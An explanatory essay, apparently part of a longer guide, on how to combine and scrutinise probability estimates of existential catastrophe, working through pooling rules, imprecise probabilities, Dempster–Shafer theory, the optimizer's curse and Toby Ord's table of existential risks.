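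*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) examines which pooling rule fits which situation. For example, the geometric mean is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. Multiplying is wrong in that case because it counts the evidence twice.

Even when two people's estimates rest on separate evidence, the result of multiplying depends on the probability each person started from. If both started at 1% instead of even odds, the person now at 0.1% has seen mildly reassuring evidence and the person now at 25% has seen very alarming evidence. Combining the two sets of evidence correctly then gives 3.2%, about a hundred times the figure in the table.

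For moderate probabilities, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds differ little. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose hurricane models give 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 35% and the geometric mean of the odds is 31%. The two means differ much more when someone gives a very low probability. Suppose 99 forecasters say 1 in 100,000 and one says 50%. Their arithmetic mean is 0.5%, almost all of it from one person, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 90,000.

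*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that logarithmic pooling may have typically done better than simple averaging on real forecasts because it gives more weight to low probabilities. But we can't tell from those tests which rule works for extinction. Logarithmic pooling also has the weakness that a single answer of 0% makes the whole group's forecast 0%.

Critics of the rule have a good counterexample, in which two surveyors inspect a flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other at 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 3 million, which makes the flat seem safe even though it would be unreasonable to sleep there. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a milder case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the reader doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the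 odds is 3.2%.

The two groups in the AI study had read the same background material, so multiplying their odds would be a mistake. The choice between the other two rules is less clear because it depends on why the groups disagreed. They used different reference classes, and anyone who thinks that one of these is right and the other irrelevant should prefer 12.6%, while someone who thinks that both groups misjudged the same evidence in opposite directions should prefer 1.8%. Authors should publish the original 25% and 0.1% beside whichever figure they choose.

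### "Dissolving" AI risk

The same choice arises within a calculation when its inputs are uncertain. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition, surveyed 42 people on a version of Carlsmith's chain, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. The essay then constructs 5,000 artificial forecasts by choosing one respondent's answer at random for each question. About half of these forecasts are below 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives the essay's headline figure of 1.6%. So many are low because a single low answer makes the whole chain improbable, however high the other answers are.

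The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion other civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The average is misleading here because it estimates how many other civilisations there are, while the question is whether there are any.

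An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so critics replied that the average probability is exactly what a decision-maker needs. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The event will happen 25% of the time, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and somebody who used that figure would turn the bet down. One critic put the arithmetic mean of the simulated forecasts at 9.65%, six times the headline. (If the random choices are independent, this mean should match the 18.7%, so the simulation and the survey averages probably didn't use quite the same inputs.)

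The essay's author answered that he meant to show the spread of results, which any single summary hides. He also had some reason to use the geometric mean, because his inputs were people's opinions. A sensible compromise from the same discussion is to combine the opinions on each step with a geometric mean, then take an arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty.

Another problem with the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is that the same overall risk can be divided in different ways. A 10% risk can be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. Whether most "worlds" are safe depends on which unknowns one treats as settled facts about the world and which as chances still to come. In this survey, the spread comes from disagreement among the respondents, who all live in the same world.

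The essay describes its method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90% to each. Their totals are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random adds two forecasts of 9% that neither person holds, and the average falls to 25%. When survey respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%, somewhat above 18.7%, as one would expect if worried people give high answers at every step.

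### Ranges instead of single numbers

Many people avoid bets with unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities explains both choices.

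One response is to describe a belief with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion. Every member gives the tested coin a 50% chance of heads, while their opinions on the untested coin range from 0 to 100%.

Ranges are especially useful when nobody knows whether two events are connected. The probability of both is then known only within limits:

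max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

If each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time, both fail between 0% and 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, which is right only if the failures are independent.

A range of probabilities that is too wide can stop a person from learning. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Someone who gives the first possibility a range of 0% to 100% will still have that range after three heads, or three thousand, because updating on evidence never changes a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. If she had started with 1% to 99%, three heads would have narrowed the range to between 88% and almost 100%.

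New information can even widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a friend writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You know nothing about the claim and can't see which side is heads. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it shows heads only if the claim is true. Because you know nothing about the claim, your range for heads is now 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this *dilation* and disagree about whether it is a fault.

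A wide range isn't a reliable sign of little evidence either. If two good witnesses contradict each other, a jury can have a great deal of evidence and still end up with a wide range.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn recommends another approach, Dempster–Shafer theory, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, and that a single probability hides how much ignorance there is.

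His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *Belief* in a star on the next roll is 1/6. At most four sides have one, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you go by the sides you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

Lohn writes such a state as three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Then

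Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C ÷ (C + N)

In the last two rows of this table, Lohn illustrates how the two groups in the AI study might have been thinking, though nobody asked them.

| State | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 25% with no ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% with great ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
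| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

Somebody who says 25% might therefore have strong evidence on both sides, or almost none. The groups in the last two rows agree exactly about the evidence *for* catastrophe, and differ by a factor of 250 only because the sceptics see much more evidence against it.

The probabilities in the table depend heavily on the formula, which leaves out I. This amounts to assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. Dividing the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead would give the die a 42% chance of showing a star and raise the sceptics' probability from 0.1% to 25%. An author who reports both a triplet and a probability should therefore also state the conversion rule.

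Combining triplets also requires a choice. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their certainty is ignorance, each has some reason to expect catastrophe and none to doubt it. Their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, higher than either expert's own. If the rest is certainty that catastrophe *won't* happen, the experts partly contradict each other. The conflict is

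0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

and they agree on catastrophe only to the extent of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Dempster's rule throws the conflict away and rescales the remainder, which gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042. (With no ignorance, this is the same as multiplying the odds.) Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict between sources, which can produce absurd results. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a fire was arson and gives lightning 1%, while another is 99% sure that it was faulty wiring and also gives lightning 1%. Lightning is the only cause that both allow, so Dempster's rule assigns it 100%. Yager's rule leaves the cause almost completely unknown, which is much more reasonable.

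Lohn calls the variety of rules and their occasional strange results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that asking experts for Belief and Plausibility is as hard as asking them for probabilities, and he wants officials to keep asking for probabilities. He proposes that they also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. This seems worthwhile even if one rejects the mathematics, since the answers would show whether two people who both say 25% mean the same thing.

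### Acting on a range

If the risk lies somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, the $10 billion measure is worth buying at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so an official still needs a rule for deciding. She could always assume the worst, but then the dangers that nobody has studied would tend to get the most money, because ignorance raises their Plausibility towards 1. She could instead use the middle of the range, but that brings back the single number that the range was supposed to replace.

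The philosopher Adam Elga made this objection with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. If a person's probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100%, each bet taken alone has an expected value between −$10 and +$15, so the person may refuse it. But somebody who refuses both gives up a guaranteed gain of $5. Elga argued that no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both, and concluded that rational beliefs should be exact.

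Other philosophers found a rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say this rule gives odd advice in other cases. Defenders of ranges add that difficulty in choosing doesn't make a description of one's evidence wrong. They are right, but officials still have to choose. The practical answer is to report the range as a description of the evidence and separately state the rule used to make the decision.

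### Three errors and their direction

Counting one source twice exaggerates its effect on an estimate. Suppose a reader puts a risk at 1%, then reads a report that raises her estimate to 10%, which multiplies the odds by 11. A colleague who has read the same report then tells her the same thing. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 11 again and reaches 55%. If the report had instead lowered her estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the same mistake would lower it further, to about 0.01%.

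Treating agreement within a community as independent makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Statisticians can say how many independent forecasters a group is worth. If n forecasters are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about as accurate as the average of nine. Forecasters who have all read alarming arguments may together overestimate the risk, and those who all dismiss unusual ideas may together underestimate it. Adding more forecasters from the same group won't reveal the shared error.

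Ranking risks by uncertain estimates makes the top one look too large, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and an analyst is equally likely to estimate each one ten times too high or ten times too low. At least one estimate will almost certainly be too high, and ranking puts the overestimates first, so the danger at the top of her list will appear to have a risk of 1 in 100.

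titotal built a simulation to see how large the effect might be for existential risks. It generates 100 threats, most with true probabilities of less than one in a million. The estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. Over thousands of runs, the threat that came top was typically overestimated 60,000-fold. In one run, a threat with a true probability of 0.00002% appeared to have one of 6.64%.

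The size of the overestimate depends on the settings. With 10 threats instead of 100, the typical overestimate is about 1,000-fold, and each tenfold cut in the usual error reduces it roughly 100-fold. But it is hard to turn the overestimate into an underestimate. Even when titotal made the analyst underestimate every threat 1,000-fold on average, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was still about ten times too high.

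The curse also exaggerates little-known dangers more than well-studied ones. titotal gave half the threats a usual error of a factor of 10 and the other half a factor of 100, with no overall difference in true probability between the two groups. The leading speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-studied one, when the well-studied one was actually about four times as dangerous.

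The simulation doesn't justify dividing a published estimate by 60,000. It assumes a distribution of true risks that nobody can check, as titotal says himself, and that makes nearly all the threats tiny from the start. It also leaves out correlated errors, which would probably weaken the effect. A different threat usually ranks first in each run, whereas real lists tend to have the same few dangers at the top. titotal attributes this to the people who compile the lists influencing each other, but those dangers may really be larger.

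The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value for such risks, and to move uncertain estimates further. Suppose typical risks are around 1 in 100,000, with true values usually within a factor of ten of that, and an analyst estimates one at 1 in 1,000. If her usual error is also a factor of ten, the corrected estimate is 1 in 10,000, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If her usual error is a factor of 100, the corrected estimate is about 1 in 40,000.

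The charity evaluator GiveWell makes a similar correction, dividing its estimate for deworming programmes by about eight because the estimate relies heavily on a single trial. titotal looked for such corrections in published estimates of existential risk and found none. To make one, an author would have to say what a typical existential risk is, which could only be another judgement.

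## A full worked example: Toby Ord's table of existential risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of eleven dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. His estimates range from about 1 in a billion for exploding stars to 1 in 10 for AI, and he puts the total risk at 1 in 6. His table is a good test of the whole procedure because it covers so many dangers. When the book came out, Michael Aird knew of no other single source that covered as many (*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, 2020).

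### What the numbers measure

Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. He has said his working assumption was that extinction and lasting collapse contribute about equally to the risk from nuclear war and from supervolcanoes. On that assumption, his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 2,000.

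Ord's figures allow for the extra effort he expects people to make to prevent a catastrophe. He writes that humanity was perhaps heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and that he expects us to remove one before pulling the trigger. Without that extra effort, he would have put the total near 1 in 3. Beard and colleagues, by contrast, generally treat published estimates as assuming that people go on reducing risk about as much as they do now. If one forecaster says 1 in 6 and another says 1 in 3, they may disagree only about how much people will do to reduce the risk.

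In the table's caption, Ord says that each figure shows the right order of magnitude and "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird found this surprisingly precise for such a subject. One reader answered that rounding to the nearest power of ten allows an error of about a factor of 3, because the halfway point between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 316. That explains the wording, but it doesn't show that any estimate in the table is accurate to within a factor of 3.

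Comparing Ord's estimates with those of other forecasters gives a rough check. Aird (2020) compiled a database of estimates that includes a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong. They estimated the chance that, within 100 years, everyone dies or civilisation collapses and never recovers. This is close to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, except that his also includes dystopias.

| Hazard | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord's figure divided by theirs |
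|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 0.8 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | 20 |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | 0.00003% | about 330 |
| Engineered pandemics (for Pamlin and Armstrong, synthetic biology) | 3.3% | 0.0001% | about 33,000 |

Only the asteroid figures agree to within a factor of 3, and asteroids are the danger with the best evidence. Pamlin and Armstrong gave a range of 0 to 10% for AI, and Ord's figure is at the top of that range.

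### The rows, labelled

| Hazard | Ord's figure | Main support | Weakest step | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Model-derived: how often stars explode nearby | What the radiation would do to life | Better models of the atmosphere |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Model-derived: known orbits | Whether anyone would survive | Studies of food and shelter after an impact |
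| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | Historical inference: past eruptions | What share of eruptions would do permanent damage | Newly found eruptions; studies of failed harvests |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Historical inference: our survival so far | Whether modern conditions resemble the past | Evidence on how travel and medicine alter the risk |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Elicited probability, informed by past crises and climate models | That the damage would be permanent | Much larger arsenals; better models of smoke |
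| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Elicited probability, informed by climate models | That extreme warming would prevent recovery | Emissions; the climate's sensitivity; damage per degree |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Elicited probability | That people could find no substitute for what they lost | A worked-out route to permanent collapse |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Elicited probability | That a disease could end humanity's prospects everywhere | Checked estimates for each step |
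| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Elicited probability | That people would lose control for good | Tests of control over very capable systems |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Elicited probability, based on speculation | There is no mechanism to examine | A record of how often new dangers turn up |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Elicited probability covering five dangers | Ord gives no separate figures | An estimate for each danger |

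Even the best-supported rows depend partly on judgement. Based on the surveys described earlier, the chance of an asteroid more than 1 km wide hitting the Earth this century is about 1 in 100,000. Leaving comets aside, Ord's estimate of 1 in a million then implies that about one such impact in ten would be an existential catastrophe. Nobody has measured that share, but even if every such impact were an existential catastrophe, the estimate would rise only to 1 in 100,000.

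The three rows at 1 in 1,000 have no such ceiling. Aird suspected that Ord's figure for other environmental damage (overpopulation, resource depletion and species loss) was too high. It is ten times his figure for natural pandemics. Ord's book reports that losing all pollinators would reduce global crop production by only 3 to 8%, which supports Aird's suspicion.

Ord explained the AI figure in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future:

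0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Progress since 2020 has made the 50% look low. A reader who now thinks such systems are almost certain this century, and keeps Ord's 20%, would get about 1 in 5, double Ord's figure. But as with Carlsmith's chain, this progress is much weaker evidence about the later step, the 20%. Aird also found it unclear what the row includes. Ord mostly describes an AI that seizes power, but he also mentions people misusing powerful AI and a gradual handover of control to machines. If the 1 in 10 leaves those out, the total risk from AI is higher.

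"Other human-made risks" combines dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord puts their total risk at 2%, an average of 0.4%, or 1 in 250, for each of the five. He must therefore consider at least one of them at least four times as dangerous as nuclear war. The table doesn't show which, but Aird guessed dystopias and nanotechnology.

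The row for unforeseen dangers is the hardest to test. It is reasonable to expect some, since a list of human-made dangers drawn up in 1920 would have left out nuclear weapons, but it is harder to justify the specific figure of 1 in 30. Ord suggested in the podcast that somebody could plot when people discovered each known danger, to see whether the discoveries are slowing down. This would give the figure a little historical support, but it wouldn't show how deadly the undiscovered dangers are.

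### How often supervolcanoes erupt

Volcanologists measure eruptions on a scale where each step means ten times as much erupted material. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it erupts at least a trillion tonnes. A 2004 study estimated that one happens every 45,000 to 714,000 years. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) re-analysed the record and estimated one every 17,000 years, with a 95% range from 5,200 to 48,000.

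Rougier and colleagues started with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years and dealt with two faults in the record. Recorded magnitudes cluster at whole numbers, partly because compilers had rounded down the values for 163 eruptions. The record also thins out going back in time, probably because evidence has been lost and not because there were fewer eruptions. For eruptions below magnitude 7.5, they kept only the recent periods in which the record looks complete. For larger ones, they used the whole 100,000 years and allowed for missing cases. That record contains only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, and the pattern among the other sizes suggests that up to about eight more remain unidentified.

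The estimate of 17,000 years is a historical inference, but it depends partly on eruptions that nobody has found. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers on existential risk often cite an older estimate by Decker that many volcanologists consider too pessimistic.

Ord's text says that an eruption as large as Toba happens once every 80,000 years, but The Precipice's *Errata* corrects this to once every 800,000 years, or 1 in 8,000 per century. Ord says he had already used the correct figure for his 1 in 10,000 estimate.

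We can use that row to calculate what share of eruptions would have to cause an existential catastrophe. If only eruptions as large as Toba could cause one, the share would be about 80% (8,000 ÷ 10,000). That is hard to believe, because humans survived Toba and some communities thrived. If any super-eruption could cause one, and super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years, the share would be only 1.7%. At one every 17,000 years, our species has lived through about 12 super-eruptions. By the rule of three used for laboratory accidents, surviving all 12 shows only that the share that would kill everyone is probably below a quarter. It is even weaker evidence about permanent collapse, because the survivors had no civilisation that could collapse.

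Keeping the share at 1.7% shows how much the new analysis matters:

| One super-eruption every | Chance per century | The row would become |
|---|---|---|
| 5,200 years | 1 in 52 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 17,000 years | 1 in 170 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 48,000 years | 1 in 480 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 714,000 years | 1 in 7,140 | 1 in 420,000 |

The estimate in this row therefore varies more than 100-fold depending on which eruption record is used. Even the highest value, though, would add only about 0.02 percentage points to Ord's total.

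### Why the rows don't add up to 1 in 6

The eleven rows add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3, while Ord's total of 1 in 6 is 16.7%. The gap is partly due to rounding and partly depends on what each row means.

Humanity can lose its future only once. If each row gives the chance that this particular danger is the one that strikes, no two rows can both come true and the total is the plain sum. But a row might instead give the chance that the danger would strike if nothing else did first. Some of these chances then overlap, and the sum counts the overlap twice. If the dangers are independent, the total is

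1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × …) = 17.8%

which is 1 in 5.6 and rounds to 1 in 6. Dangers with a shared cause overlap more. For example, governments that handle AI badly may also handle biotechnology badly, so that the worlds in which one goes wrong are often the worlds in which the other does. However the dangers are related, the total can't be below the largest row, 10%, or above the sum, 19.0%.

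The table also divides the risk by final cause, so it doesn't show how much earlier events contribute. In the podcast's summary, Ord estimates that war between great powers effectively contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk this century, over ten times his figure for nuclear war. Such a war might drive countries to build biological weapons or develop AI carelessly. On Aird's reading, Ord also thinks that removing climate change from the next century would lower the total risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, compared with the 0.1 points listed in the climate change row. The other rows already include these contributions, so adding them to the 1 in 6 total would count them twice.

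Grouping the rows by their support shows where the total comes from:

| Support | Rows | Combined risk | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records or physical models limit the risk | Stars, asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Records or models support the early steps, and judgement the outcome | Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 0.3% | 1.6% |
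| Judgement dominates | AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen and other human-made risks | 18.7% | 98.3% |

AI accounts for 53% of the sum. Rejecting all four rows in the last group would leave a total of about 1 in 310. If the AI figure could be three times higher or lower, it could lie between 3.3% and 30%, a range three times as wide as the combined contribution of the other ten rows.

### What Ord changed in 2024

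In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed much. He believed the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he saw no clear direction of change for pandemics or AI.

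For climate change, Ord separates two kinds of improvement. The danger itself shrank because emissions are now heading for a path between the lower two of the four scenarios that climate scientists had used, partly because people acted. Scientists also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming look less likely, but the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide had not changed. Anyone who updates a risk estimate should record whether the danger shrank or the knowledge of it improved, since only the former shows that a policy works.

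A reader objected that, over the same period, the IPCC had come to expect worse damage at a given temperature. Ord agreed that "mixed" might describe climate change better. His original verdict had covered how much carbon people emit and how much warming it causes, but not how much harm the warming does, which is the least certain of the three.

On nuclear war, he pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a collapse in funding for work on arms control, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which was due to expire in February 2026. He thought stockpiles would probably grow, which matters for the row's weakest step, from war to extinction. He had not put the risk above 1 in 1,000 partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction, and larger arsenals might provide one.

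For pandemics, researchers had developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and Ord worried that language models would help people who wanted to cause one. For AI, he was somewhat reassured that the leading systems had become language models, which are not by nature agents that pursue goals. Companies have since built capable agents out of them, as he expected they could, so this is now less reassuring. He also thought competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk, while governments' new interest had reduced it.

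These verdicts are useful for deciding what to watch, but they can't be checked as numbers can. The nuclear risk could have tripled, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 333, and Ord's rounded figure would still be 1 in 1,000. That would add only 0.2 percentage points to the total. A rise in the AI figure from 10% to 12% would add about ten times as much, and the rounding would hide that too.

### Where 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics comes from

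Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made three estimates of this risk in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The simplest uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one.

Another estimate starts from Gryphon Scientific's 0.002% to 0.1% a year for accidental pandemics from American influenza research. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double it to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assume that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be an existential catastrophe:

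0.00016 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year
0.008 × 0.0001 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

They call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", but raising it would not always be enough to reach Ord's estimate. At the top of the range, we would expect 0.8 pandemics per century, and 4% of them would have to be existential catastrophes to match his figure. At the bottom, we would expect only 0.016, so even if every one were an existential catastrophe, the risk would be 1.6%, half of Ord's.

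Their remaining estimate extends power laws from past attacks and wars to an event that kills more than 5 billion people. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, a fitted exponent of 0.5 gives

(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

per attack. With one attack a year and a 10% chance that such losses lead to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

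| Estimate | Risk per century |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
| Laboratory research and its misuse | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law for warfare | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ord | 1 in 30 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest figure is 12,500 times their lowest, and Ord's estimate is higher than all of them. Only the survey figure is close to Ord's, and the survey is a collection of judgements too.

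The estimate for terrorism also seems too high on its own assumptions. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but of the 42 incidents behind the rate of one a year, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the estimate to about 1 in 300,000 per century.

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and the risk from natural ones at 1 in 10,000, and he explained the difference to Wiblin and colleagues. He argued that humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risk could be. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and killing the host helps them only by accident, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult may be trying to kill as many people as possible. He doesn't think much of the risk comes from well-meant research, because its products remain fairly similar to natural diseases.

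Thorstad objects that this argument doesn't support the number, and he seems to be right. Intent is a good reason to expect a higher risk, but Ord's two figures differ by a factor of more than 300, and his explanation would fit a factor of 10 or 1,000 just as well.

James Fodor also gave his own estimate of the probability of extinction, 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. He considered five conditions: a sufficiently deadly disease is possible, making it becomes feasible, somebody makes and releases it, public health measures fail to stop it, and medicine fails to stop it. If each condition had the same probability given the earlier ones, that probability would be about 7% on Fodor's estimate and about 51% on Ord's. Two people's estimates can therefore differ more than 16,000-fold even if neither holds an extreme view about any single condition. Fodor says that readers shouldn't take his estimates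 very seriously either, and critics disputed several of his inputs.

Defenders of a high figure have three replies. One is that Ord's estimate covers lasting collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. This broader definition probably explains only a small part of such a large gap.

A stronger reply is that estimates from past events leave out the main danger, which is that technology will let more people make such weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make this point about their own models, which they call conservative. But the point doesn't imply any particular number. Their two power-law estimates add up to about 1 in 5,300 per century, so getting from there to 1 in 30 requires arguing that new technology multiplies the risk by about 175. That argument would also have to account for better vaccines and earlier detection, which come from the same science.

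The last reply is that specialists can't publish all their reasons, because a detailed account of how a disease could kill everyone might help someone make one. This is a sensible precaution, and the private argument may be stronger than the public one. But that possibility gives outsiders no reason to accept the estimate of 1 in 30. Independent reviewers with access to the private reasons could publish a probability for each step and leave out the details.

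Surveys of specialists don't settle the matter. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1% among experts on biological risk and 0.01% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* has newer forecasts from 46 experts, but they are for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Those forecasts help with the step about release, but extinction would take several orders of magnitude more deaths than that threshold.

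### The total, restated

Anyone who quotes Ord's total could give its basis in the same paragraph:

In 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 6, after allowing for efforts to prevent one. He counts extinction and a permanent collapse or dystopia as existential catastrophes. The eleven risks he lists add up to 19%. Of this, 18.7 percentage points rest mainly on his own judgement: 10 for AI, 3.3 for engineered pandemics, 3.3 for dangers that nobody has foreseen and 2 for other human-made risks. No record of past cases or tested model yields these figures, and other published estimates for engineered pandemics range from about 1 in 50 to 1 in a million. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage contribute 0.3 points. Records and models support parts of those estimates, but not the claim that the damage would be permanent. Natural dangers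 contribute about 0.02 points, an estimate that humanity's long survival and surveys of asteroids help to limit. Better evidence about whether people can keep control of very capable AI would change the total most.
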